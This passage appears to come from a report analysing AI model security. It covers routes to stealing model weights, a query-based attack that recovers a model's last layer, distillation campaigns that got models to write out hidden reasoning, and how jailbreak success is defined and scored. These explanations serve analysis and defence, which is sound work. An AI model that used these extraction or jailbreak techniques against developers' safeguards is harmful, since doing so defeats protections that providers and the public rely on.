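RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights and sorted them into nine categories. An intruder might run unauthorised code on the developer's machines, use stolen credentials, subvert the system that grants access, or bypass that system. Other categories cover access to the developer's data or networks, physical entry to its premises, tampering with hardware or software from suppliers, and recruiting or coercing employees. The last covers methods specific to AI, such as recovering a model through its outputs.

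The researchers also graded attackers by the resources behind a single operation.

| Grade | Attacker | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy opportunities | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
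| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The five security levels correspond to these grades. A developer at level 3 can probably stop attackers of the third grade and below, but not a leading state's hackers. The same country can appear in either of the last two rows, depending on how badly it wants the weights.

To meet a level, a company has to defend against every route that attackers of that grade could realistically use. A company with excellent defences against hackers is not at level 3 if a disgruntled engineer can walk out with the weights on a hard drive. Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the study, explains in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, that the researchers estimated how feasible each route would be for each kind of attacker. These estimates make the scale more useful than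 a checklist of precautions, though they depend on expert judgement.

### Which attackers do developers expect to stop?

Anthropic introduced stronger protections, called ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. They included more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers without state backing. For example, a second employee has to approve access to the weights, and staff computers run only approved software.

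That month the company also narrowed the list of attackers the standard covers. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the revised standard excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used "sophisticated insider" to include any insider who has continuing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. These people are the best placed to steal the weights, even if they know little about hacking. RAND's third grade of attacker includes insiders, so a company could meet the ASL-3 standard, which doesn't require protection against sophisticated insiders, without reaching RAND's level 3.

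Anthropic gave two reasons for the exclusion. It intended the standard to prevent large numbers of people from using an unguarded model to make weapons, and it thought a widely effective jailbreak was more likely than theft to make this possible. It also said that so few employees could steal the weights that they didn't change the risk much. Having few potential thieves makes a theft less likely, but it does little to limit the harm a theft could do, because one employee who posted the file online would give everyone an unguarded model.

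The February report also excluded states capable of novel attacks using "zero-day" flaws, which the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The August report repeated the exclusion and added that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, could withstand such attackers. The company expects the problem to get harder because it is using more data centres, some better protected than others, and AI is improving faster than defences. Blocking other ways to copy or misuse a model also makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

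Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are more demanding than its current protections. It recommends security roughly at RAND's level 4 once models can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate AI research. In the second case, it also recommends safeguards against malicious insiders, including a company's chief executive. But Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally, because a developer that paused to meet them might fall behind less careful competitors.

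On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews had put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's level 3 (recounted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the reviews and said that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair objection to a precise rating, but it matters less for the larger claim that a capable state could steal the weights, because Anthropic excludes such attackers from those it says it can withstand.

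The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, lets them write much of their own threat model rather than setting a RAND level. Its safety and security chapter asks developers of the models that pose the greatest risks to say which attackers their protections are meant to stop. The list must include outsiders without state backing, insiders and any other attackers the developer expects. The developer must then choose protections to match, and maintain them until it publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

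### Recovering weights from a model's answers

An attacker who can't access the weight files may still learn something about the weights by sending the model ordinary queries. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed how to recover the last layer of several commercial models.

Before choosing the next token, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of h numbers, called a hidden vector. The last layer turns this vector into a score for every token the model knows. If x is the text, g(x) the hidden vector and W a matrix of weights with one row for each token, the scores are

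$$z = W\,g(x)$$

The model then converts the scores into probabilities. A model usually produces far more scores than it has hidden numbers. One version of LLaMA, Meta's open model, scores 32,000 tokens from a hidden vector of only 4,096 numbers. The 32,000 scores therefore can't vary independently, and the attack exploits this.

Suppose a model knows only five words and has h = 2. An attacker sends three prompts and writes each set of five scores as a column:

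$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&3&2\\2&1&-1\\3&4&1\\4&7&3\\-1&2&3\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{scores}}=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\\2&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}}_{W}\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&3&2\\2&1&-1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{hidden vectors}}$$

The attacker sees only the scores on the left. The third column is the second minus the first. A fourth prompt would also produce a combination of the first two columns, because every hidden vector is a combination of the first two hidden vectors. The rank, which is the number of independent columns, is 2, so the attacker has learned that h is 2.

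With a real model, the attacker sends more than h random prompts and finds the rank of the resulting table. Computers round their numbers, so no column is an exact combination of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition, which measures how much each independent direction contributes to the table. The contributions drop sharply after the first h, and the rest are rounding error. On five of six open models, the method found h exactly or was off by one. On the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it found 757 instead of the published 768, and further checks showed that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

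### What the recovered numbers leave out

The attacker can also recover most of the information in W. In the toy case, the first two columns of scores are W multiplied by a 2 × 2 matrix of hidden numbers, which the attacker doesn't know. Call this matrix G. The attacker then has WG, and

$$W\,g(x) = (WG)\,\big(G^{-1}g(x)\big)$$

A model with WG as its last layer and correspondingly altered hidden vectors would give exactly the same scores, so an attacker can't tell from the scores alone which version is real. The attacker's version still preserves the relations between words. For example, the third row of W is the sum of the first two, (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the attacker's version, the third row, (3, 4), is also the sum of the first two, (1, 3) and (2, 1).

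For the LLaMA model with 4,096 hidden numbers, W contains about 131 million weights, and the unknown G contains about 17 million numbers. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could in theory narrow G down to a rotation or reflection, but had no efficient way to do it. They also proved that nobody can recover W exactly from the scores of a transformer (the usual kind of language model) with the standard connections between its layers.

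Even a perfect copy of W, the last layer, would contain less than 2% of the about 7 billion parameters in this version of LLaMA. A thief who had only that layer couldn't run the model, because the earlier layers compute the hidden vectors. Researchers had previously recovered nearly whole networks through queries, but those networks were much smaller and simpler, and the methods don't work on the components of a modern language model.

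The recovered layer still reveals the size of the hidden vector, which gives a rough idea of how large the model is. Many developers keep model size secret. The layer might also help with later attacks, though Carlini and colleagues present this only as a possibility.

### How the attack worked on commercial models

No commercial service that Carlini and colleagues knew of gave customers the complete list of scores. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities, for only the five most likely tokens. But customers could also use a feature called logit bias to raise or lower the scores of up to 300 tokens of their choice, for example to stop a chatbot from using a particular word.

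The two features together exposed the hidden scores. An attacker could raise five tokens by the same large amount, which would push them all into the top five. If p<sub>i</sub> and p<sub>j</sub> are the probabilities the service then reports for two of them,

$$\log p_i-\log p_j=z_i-z_j$$

because the equal increases cancel out. By keeping one token in every group of five, the attacker can put all the scores on a common scale, and can then carry out the attack as before.

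Carlini and colleagues spent under $20 to recover the whole last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to the unknown matrix G. They found that the models' hidden vectors contain 1,024 and 2,048 numbers, respectively. For gpt-3.5-turbo, they spent under $200 to find the size of the hidden vector and estimated that recovering the layer would cost less than $2,000 in queries.

OpenAI approved the extraction of its models' last layers in advance and helped confirm the results. The researchers then deleted the data. They also warned the other services they knew to be vulnerable. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. One way to do this is to report the probabilities as they were before the customer's adjustments, so that raising a token's score no longer reveals anything about that token.

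### A break-in and a series of permitted questions

Someone could steal a model's weights files with the same methods they would use to steal an unreleased film. The theft doesn't depend on how the model learned or responds to prompts, so NIST's taxonomy doesn't cover it, even though the thief could get the entire model.

Recovery through queries exploits the model's design, but the attacker uses a valid account and documented features, and sends only requests that a paying customer may send. Even thousands of these queries might come from a researcher studying how the model assigns probabilities. They count as an attack when the sender is trying to recover numbers that the provider wants to keep secret. Carlini and colleagues had OpenAI's permission, but a rival who sent the same queries without it would have been an attacker, and would also have broken any ban on reverse engineering in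 the contract.

The attacker is a customer, so the provider can't block this attack by keeping strangers out. It can charge more, watch for unusual query patterns or restrict the features that reveal the scores. Restricting those features also affects honest customers, such as a developer who compares a model's probabilities to judge how confident it is in an answer.

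## Is training on another model's answers an attack?

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely do it with their own models, and the method is the same when a competitor uses it. In 2026, American AI companies and security agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on a huge scale, and many of the accusers called this an attack. The word fits some of the alleged conduct much better than the rest, because the accused companies got the outputs in very different ways.

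### From a list of questions to a student model

Engineers train a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" model. They usually want a student that is cheaper to run than the teacher but nearly as good at certain tasks.

Suppose a rival of the tutoring company wants an algebra tutor of its own. It collects a few thousand algebra problems, sends them to the tutoring chatbot and saves the replies. It then takes a small model whose weights anyone can download and trains it on the saved problems and replies, until the model responds in much the same way to problems it has never seen. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, write these steps as

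$$\mathcal{D}=\{(q_i,r_i)\}_{i=1}^{B},\qquad f_S=\mathrm{Train}(\mathcal{D})$$

where q<sub>i</sub> is a query, r<sub>i</sub> is the reply used for training, B is the number of queries the rival can afford and f<sub>S</sub> is the finished student. In the simplest version, training lowers the student's loss on the saved replies, so the student gets better at predicting what the teacher would write. Unlike someone who recovers a model's last layer through queries, the rival learns none of the teacher's weights. It gets similar behaviour from different numbers.

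The teacher can also grade the student's answers instead of supplying its own, and the student then learns to earn higher grades.

A developer that distils its own model can give the student more to learn from, such as the probabilities behind each word, but otherwise follows the same steps as an outsider. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, distinguishes the two cases by permission. Its *Issue Brief* (2026) classes distillation as "authorized" if it happens within a company or under an open model's permissive licence. "Adversarial" distillation often involves covert access and a breach of the developer's terms.

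Security researchers use harsher names for training one model on another's answers. Liu and colleagues call the teacher model a "victim" and the student a "surrogate", and test six "extraction attacks", one of which is a standard distillation method from 2016. The victims in their experiments were versions of Llama and Qwen with downloadable weights, so the tests took nothing that the developers had withheld.

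### Why reasoning is worth more than an answer

Many recent models write out a long chain of working before they answer, which researchers call a reasoning trace. In the tutoring chatbot's garden problem, the answer is "5 metres by 8". A student model trained on that answer alone learns little except that this garden measures 5 by 8. A trace would also contain the steps:

$$w(w+3)=40\;\Rightarrow\; w^2+3w-40=0\;\Rightarrow\;(w-5)(w+8)=0$$

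It would then reject −8, because a garden can't have a negative width. Training on the trace makes each of these steps more likely, and the same steps work for other gardens.

O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, describes a test from OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* in which student models trained on exact reasoning traces did better on coding and defensive security tasks than those trained on summaries of the traces.

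Developers therefore tend to hide the traces. A customer may receive only a summary, along with an encrypted copy of the reasoning or a reference to it, which the customer's software sends back with the next message so that the model can continue its reasoning. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), people exploited this by copying encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asking the model there to write it out in plain text. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says that they "did not break our encryption" or compromise a database. They got the model to copy out text they could not read themselves, much as people do when they extract a system prompt.

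Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the same trick being used against Claude, along with simpler ones, such as asking the model to translate its earlier reasoning into other languages. One lab sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique. Most failed, but the lab then used the successful techniques on a larger scale.

It isn't always clear that a reasoning trace was ever hidden. In February, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. A model that does this writes a new explanation, which may differ from its original reasoning. Plenty of people also ask chatbots to show their working because they want to understand the answer.

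OpenAI and Anthropic have since made hidden reasoning harder to extract. For example, if a customer edits an earlier message, OpenAI's API now drops the reasoning that followed it. In OpenAI's internal test, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei objects that customers pay for this reasoning and need to see it, because it is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong.

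### What the companies reported in 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By September it was accusing seven labs, and it alleged much larger totals for some of them.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
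|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total given |
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No total given |

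These totals don't show how many of Claude's answers were used to train other models. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude to help develop its training systems. The totals also don't show how much a student model improved. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions, concedes that outsiders can't easily measure this improvement. Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the labs had collected.

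Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the labs mostly used resellers known as "transfer stations". These resellers create thousands of accounts with false identities, stolen cards and stolen API keys, then pass their customers' requests on to Claude. Uren (2026) writes in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that their customers also include students, professors and hobbyists, who may pay 70% to 90% less than the official price. Some resellers keep the cost down by selling records of the conversations to model developers.

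OpenAI's case in September was much smaller. It found 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and had counted 15,000 suspicious users by the time it stopped the campaign on 28 July. These users wanted hidden reasoning, which is worth more per exchange than ordinary answers. OpenAI said that people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, but CyberScoop notes that it offered no evidence. Anthropic had given more detail in February, when it said that account data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, though outsiders cannot verify the match.

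### How a breach of terms becomes an attack

*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, already listed model extraction among eleven kinds of attack. Liu and colleagues treat copying a model's abilities through its answers as a form of model extraction, even though the weights stay secret. That settles the technical label, but the companies and agencies also had to explain what made the activity wrong.

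In February, Anthropic gave two reasons for calling the distillation an attack. The labs had used fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms and regional restrictions. They had also used Claude in an unusual way, and Anthropic wrote that "the pattern" distinguishes a distillation attack from normal use. For example, a request for expert data analysis is harmless by itself but looks suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

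The pattern is good evidence of what someone is doing, but it doesn't make the use unauthorised. A bank choosing a chatbot might also send it thousands of similar questions. In September Anthropic defined "illicit distillation" more narrowly, as an industrial-scale, covert campaign to copy a model's capabilities without authorisation. A university group that openly trained a small model on 10,000 of Claude's answers might break the terms, but it would not fit this definition.

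American security agencies took a different view in a joint advisory on 8 September (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They wrote that the companies use several pathways "to gain unauthorized access, consequently violating U.S. AI companies' terms of use". They thus treat the access as unauthorised to begin with and the breach of terms as a result.

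That order makes sense for stolen API keys. But the agencies also mention premium subscriptions that the companies bought in bulk and shared among their engineers. If the buyer paid for a subscription and gave no false details, the order is reversed, because the access is unauthorised only if it breaches the terms. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Van Buren* made that argument much harder to make under American hacking law.

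OpenAI was more careful, defining adversarial distillation as the "systematic and unauthorized use" of a model's outputs or reasoning. Here "unauthorized" describes how people use the text rather than how they obtained it. OpenAI said the operators had manipulated the model and violated its terms of service, and it called the episode a "campaign" in the title. The words "attack" and "encryption bypass" appear in CyberScoop's headline.

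Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, had already written in an April memo, quoted by ASIS International, that the distillation campaigns used jailbreaking "to expose proprietary information". That description fits the extraction of hidden reasoning, but not the collection of ordinary answers, which the model gives to any customer who asks.

Just Security considers the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act a fairly direct fit because the labs used fraudulent credentials. It also cites a proposal by Benjamin Jensen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, for a new law to "criminalize intentional distillation that violates terms of service". The proposal suggests that breaking the terms is not already clearly a crime.

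### Models that came out too late

The dates in the joint advisory are inconsistent. The NSA, CISA and FBI list 12 American models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes Claude 3.7, released in February 2025, GPT-5, released in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, so it could not have used any of these three models to train the original versions. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also came out after the period the agencies give.

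The agencies may have meant later versions, though the period would still be wrong. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and kept releasing models under the V3 name until the end of that year, so it could have trained one of those on GPT-5's answers.

The mistake weakens the list as evidence about the models that made DeepSeek famous. It doesn't clear DeepSeek, because GPT-4 and GPT-4o, also on the list, came out early enough to help train the originals. The agencies also argue that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the value of distilled data. Judging that claim would require knowing which answers went into the version that cost $5.6 million.

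The agencies also list GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled. This is odd because OpenAI released that model's weights under a permissive licence, so training on its answers looks like authorised distillation under the Frontier Model Forum's definition.

### The reply from China and the charge of hypocrisy

None of the three labs that Anthropic accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story. The Chinese government responded later, after American officials threatened sanctions over Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce said that the accusations had no evidence or legal basis. It also called them a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The ministry added that Chinese models had come out soon after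 American ones, presumably to suggest that there was little time for copying. That argument is weak if labs can switch targets quickly, and Anthropic says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) gives examples of the double standard. Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, two well-known academic models, were trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, and few people called that theft. This is a good example, although neither project needed thousands of fake accounts. The paper also cites Cursor, an American coding company that built a product on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and did not say so until developers noticed. Cursor may have owed Moonshot more credit, but Moonshot had published the model's weights for others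 to build on.

Fudan University also argues that distillation can't explain DeepSeek's more efficient model designs. The argument is persuasive about the designs themselves, since a teacher model's answers don't reveal how to build an efficient network. But a lab could still design its own network and then train it on answers from someone else's model.

The legal objection is stronger. *Stealing the mind of a machine* (Karim, 2026) compares distillation to a student who attends a professor's public lectures, takes careful notes and later teaches a condensed course. American copyright law requires a human author, as a court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, so text that a model writes by itself may have no copyright. Copyright also doesn't protect methods or ideas, and distillation copies a way of behaving more than particular sentences.

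A developer's contract may forbid customers to train competing models on its model's answers, whether or not anyone owns those answers. But a contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it. Trade-secret law might cover hidden reasoning, which developers try to keep secret, though Just Security calls applying it to extracted outputs a novel question. The law would be harder to apply to ordinary answers, because the developer sells them to the public.

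Critics also accuse the developers of hypocrisy for training their own models on other people's writing without asking. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books. When the company complained about distillation five months later, Elon Musk asked how anyone dared "steal the stuff Anthropic stole from human coders".

Just Security answers that the two kinds of conduct are not equivalent. The Chinese labs used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around access restrictions, while authors can take American developers to court. It adds that the US government has its own interest in keeping these capabilities from the Chinese military, regardless of how American companies behaved. Anthropic also argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep safeguards such as those that stop people from using Claude to develop biological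 weapons.

The answer about fraudulent accounts is a good one, but it treats the fraud as the main wrong rather than the training, so it gives a developer no complaint against a rival that signs up honestly. A developer that ignored websites' requests not to copy their pages is also in a weak position to call it an attack when someone else ignores its terms of service. The safety argument avoids the charge of hypocrisy, but it applies equally to a lab that builds a dangerous model without copying anyone.

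### Deception, circumvention and harm

There are at least three possible reasons for calling distillation an attack: the trainer deceived the developer to gain access, circumvented a technical restriction, or harmed the developer. In most of the disputed cases, some of these reasons apply and others don't.

| Case | Deception to gain access | Circumvention of a technical restriction | Harm to the developer |
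|---|---|---|---|
| A lab uses fake accounts to evade a block on its country and collects ordinary answers | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the student model competes |
| A customer with an honest account gets the model to write out hidden reasoning for a rival model | No | Yes | Yes, if the student model competes |
| A customer with an honest account trains a rival on ordinary answers, against the terms | No | No | Yes, if the student model competes |
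| A lab buys transcripts from a reseller | Not by the lab | Not by the lab | Yes, if the student model competes |
| A student in a blocked country uses a fake account for help with an essay | Yes | Yes | Very little |
| A developer distils its own model | No | No | No |

A test based on deception would cover most of what Anthropic reported. It would also cover the student with the essay, who gained access the same way as the labs but isn't distilling anything, so it is a test for account fraud. Microsoft likewise sued some members of Storm-2139 over unlawful access alone. A developer might argue that accepting its terms while planning to break them is also deceptive, but that would make every deliberate breach of contract an attack.

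Circumvention is the best test of whether taking hidden reasoning counts as an attack. OpenAI encrypted the reasoning to keep it from customers, and the operators got around that protection without breaking the encryption. Their campaign violated confidentiality in the ordinary sense and would have done so even if every account had been genuine. A rival that pays for ordinary answers and trains on them does not meet the test, because the developer provided those answers willingly and only its terms limited their use. Developers could try to bring more cases under the test by adding restrictions, though this would do some harm to honest customers. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend "subtly" altering the answers given to suspected distillers. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that all the methods it describes also have benign uses, so some innocent customers would probably get worse answers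 without knowing why.

Defining an attack by the harm it does would cover every case in which a distilled model takes business from its teacher, but a rival that trained a cheaper model from scratch would do the same damage. This definition also leaves out failed attempts. Most of the 12,000 test requests for Claude's reasoning got nothing, yet a lab that sends such requests is attempting an attack, just as someone who guesses the wrong password is. Harm is more useful for judging how serious an attack was than for deciding whether there was one.

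The customers of the company doing the training can also be victims. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, passed off its replies as their own models' work and kept exchanges for training. Moonshot relayed nearly 300,000 requests in ten days. One, from an engineer at a Chinese state-owned company, contained working passwords and internal code. The engineer had no way of knowing that an American company would receive them.

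The purchased transcripts are the hardest case. SenseTime trained on conversations with Claude that it had bought from data vendors, who got them from apps and resellers that had recorded their users, often without asking them. SenseTime didn't need an Anthropic account or send Claude any queries to get these transcripts, so it is hard to say what it attacked.

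## What does a jailbreak violate?

A jailbreak violates a developer's rule about the model's outputs by getting the model to produce what it is supposed to refuse. The person who writes it usually gets only an answer and leaves the weights, training data and service untouched, unlike someone who takes what the developer wants to keep, such as by stealing weights or extracting hidden reasoning.

Such a rule mostly protects people outside the system, like the celebrities in Storm-2139's images. But some rules protect the user, such as the tutoring chatbot's ban on full solutions, and a ban on swearing mainly protects the developer's reputation.

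Published definitions of a jailbreak differ on whether the model's answer must be harmful. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) defines jailbreaks as "techniques that bypass a model's safeguards". Rando and colleagues also require the input to generate "harmful" content. A student who gets the tutoring chatbot to solve the garden problem has jailbroken it under the first definition, if the company's rule counts as a safeguard, but not under the second.

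### A broken rule, a bypassed safeguard or real help

When people say someone has jailbroken a model, they may mean that its output broke the developer's policy, that the user got past a safeguard, or that the user got real help towards causing harm. A serious jailbreak involves all three, but they can occur separately.

| Case | Breaks the policy on outputs | Gets past a safeguard | Helps someone cause harm |
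|---|---|---|---|
| A model answers a forbidden request the first time someone asks | Yes | No | Perhaps |
| A user gets a polite chatbot to swear | Yes | Yes | No |
| A programmer gets a harmless question past an over-sensitive filter | No | Yes | No |
| Someone works out dangerous knowledge from permitted answers | No | No | Yes |

The first case is common with weakly protected models. For *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Vicuna, an open model. A second model, acting as judge, rated 12 of the answers as specific and convincing enough to count as successes. These answers revealed a problem with Vicuna, although the researchers had not circumvented any safeguard to get them.

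### How researchers score success

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of forbidden requests for which an attack works. The simplest way to calculate it is to search each reply for stock refusal phrases and count the attack as successful if there are none. This takes little computation, but it also counts nonsense, evasions and answers to some other question as successes.

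Another method is to ask a second language model whether the reply is harmful. The result depends on that model's criteria. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, describe a reply that contains gleeful swearing and repeats fragments of the question without answering it. Two existing automated methods rated it a complete success.

Their own method, StrongREJECT, also uses a model as the judge but gives it a rubric about usefulness. The judge decides whether the reply is a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0), and rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is, each from 1 to 5. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

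$$(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

A refusal always scores 0. A reply rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.625. A reply that is neither specific nor convincing scores 0, even if the model did not refuse.

To compare the methods, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 replies for how fully the attack had succeeded. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overstated success by an average of 0.484, and two judges from earlier papers overstated it by 0.208 and 0.152. The StrongREJECT rubric was off by 0.012, and HarmBench, a classifier that other researchers released at about the same time, by 0.013. Phrase matching also tended to rank the attacks in the wrong order; its rank correlation with the human ratings was −0.394.

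Nguyen and colleagues found an even larger gap when they tested eight attacks on three open models. One attack translated requests into languages that are rare in training data. Its success rate was 96.0% by phrase matching, 62.7% by a trained classifier and 2.7% by a judge using the StrongREJECT rubric. It ranked first among the attacks by phrase matching and by the classifier, but last by the StrongREJECT judge. The researchers read the 50 Vicuna replies that the classifier's selection step had picked out, and 31 of them merely translated the request back into English.

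A stricter method does not always lower the score. Another attack, based on fictional scenarios, had no successes under the trained classifier but scored 37.3% under the rubric. Nguyen and colleagues had no human ratings of these replies, so they can't say which method was right. They also used a different judge from the one Souly and colleagues had checked against human ratings.

The number of attempts matters as much as the scoring. Llama 2, another open model, refused all 50 requests when Nguyen and colleagues sent each one once. When they sent each request 100 times in the same words, every request had at least one success under phrase matching, and half had at least one under the rubric. A provider could reasonably call this an attack if the person kept asking in order to get round the refusals, but each message would look the same as the first.

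Models can still be unsafe when reported attack success rates are inflated. Most of the 37 attacks Souly and colleagues tested on their full set of requests produced poor answers. But an attacker who tried all 37 and kept the best answer to each request would have scored 0.95 against GPT-4o and 0.96 against a version of Llama 3.1.

A high StrongREJECT score means that the model gave useful answers instead of refusing. Even a perfect score is not evidence of real help towards harm, because it does not show that the answers gave the user anything they could not easily have found elsewhere. Souly and colleagues chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, partly so that publishing the replies would not be dangerous.

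### The jailbreak tax

Some jailbreaks make a model worse at the task the attacker wants done. This is hard to measure with dangerous requests, because few people can judge the answers and testing them would be unwise. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *The Jailbreak Tax* by making models refuse harmless questions whose answers are easy to check.

In some tests they instructed or trained a model to refuse maths or biology. In others they reworded school maths problems to mention bombs or drug trafficking, so that the model's existing safety training made it refuse. They then applied eight jailbreaks and checked the answers. If the original model gets a share B of the questions right, and the jailbroken model gets a share J right among those it answers, the tax is

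$$\frac{B-J}{B}$$

The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 normally solved 93.9% of the school maths problems. The most damaging jailbreak cut that share by about 91%, which would leave it solving roughly 8%. Other jailbreaks barely reduced its accuracy, so refusal training had not destroyed the ability. How often a jailbreak got an answer did not predict how good the answer was. With the reworded problems, some jailbreaks got answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku more than 99% of the time, but its accuracy fell by up to 26%.

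This tax might provide some protection when a safeguard fails, but the evidence is mixed on whether it shrinks as models improve. Nikolić and colleagues found no sign that it was smaller for larger versions of Llama. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, found that it was smaller for stronger models. The study tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions, most of them about biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, with the most time to reason, lost 7.7%.

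The newer study is the better guide to current models. It used stronger models, and most of its jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had been attacking real safeguards. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. They conclude that developers should not count on the jailbreak tax when arguing that a model is safe. Longer tasks may be an exception, since a preliminary test of a version of Opus 4.6 working as an agent found an average loss of 40%.

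### Benchmarks that forbid what developers allow

A success rate can also be wrong because it counts answers to requests that were never forbidden. Souly and colleagues found a benchmark that asked for ways to use marijuana edibles without smoking. This is legal in many places, and GPT-4 readily answered the question. No jailbreak is needed to get that answer, so counting it as a success provides no evidence about any safeguard.

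*How (not) to hack AI?*, a talk at a 2025 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, made a broader version of this complaint. According to its abstract, developers have been moving away from judgmental refusals, and what researchers count as a successful attack is often a result of that change. Many safety benchmarks don't match current industry policies. Suppose a benchmark treats any discussion of drug doses as a failure, but a developer wants its model to give this information to reduce overdoses. The model will look easy to jailbreak because it is doing what the developer intended.

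The talk also criticised researchers for concentrating on elaborate computer-generated attacks and mostly ignoring people who keep pressing a model over several messages until it complies. Schwinn and colleagues describe a similar problem with copyright. Some benchmarks count reproducing protected text as a security failure, although some developers never told their models to avoid it. A single score that combines this with other failures confuses how well a model follows its rules with what those rules are.

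A benchmark that judged each model by its developer's own policy would measure circumvention more fairly, but a developer could then improve its score by forbidding less. To find out which model is most dangerous, a researcher needs to test them all on the same list of harmful requests, including any that a lenient developer permits.

### One forbidden answer or many permitted ones

All these methods score a reply by its content. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) argue in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* that this overlooks a second kind of adversary. A *security adversary* wants the model to produce a forbidden output, whereas an *inferential adversary* wants to know something forbidden and can try to work it out from answers that are individually acceptable.

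For the security adversary, let T<sub>q</sub> be the set of forbidden outputs for an input q. The adversary's score for an output a is

$$s(q,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a\in T_q\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

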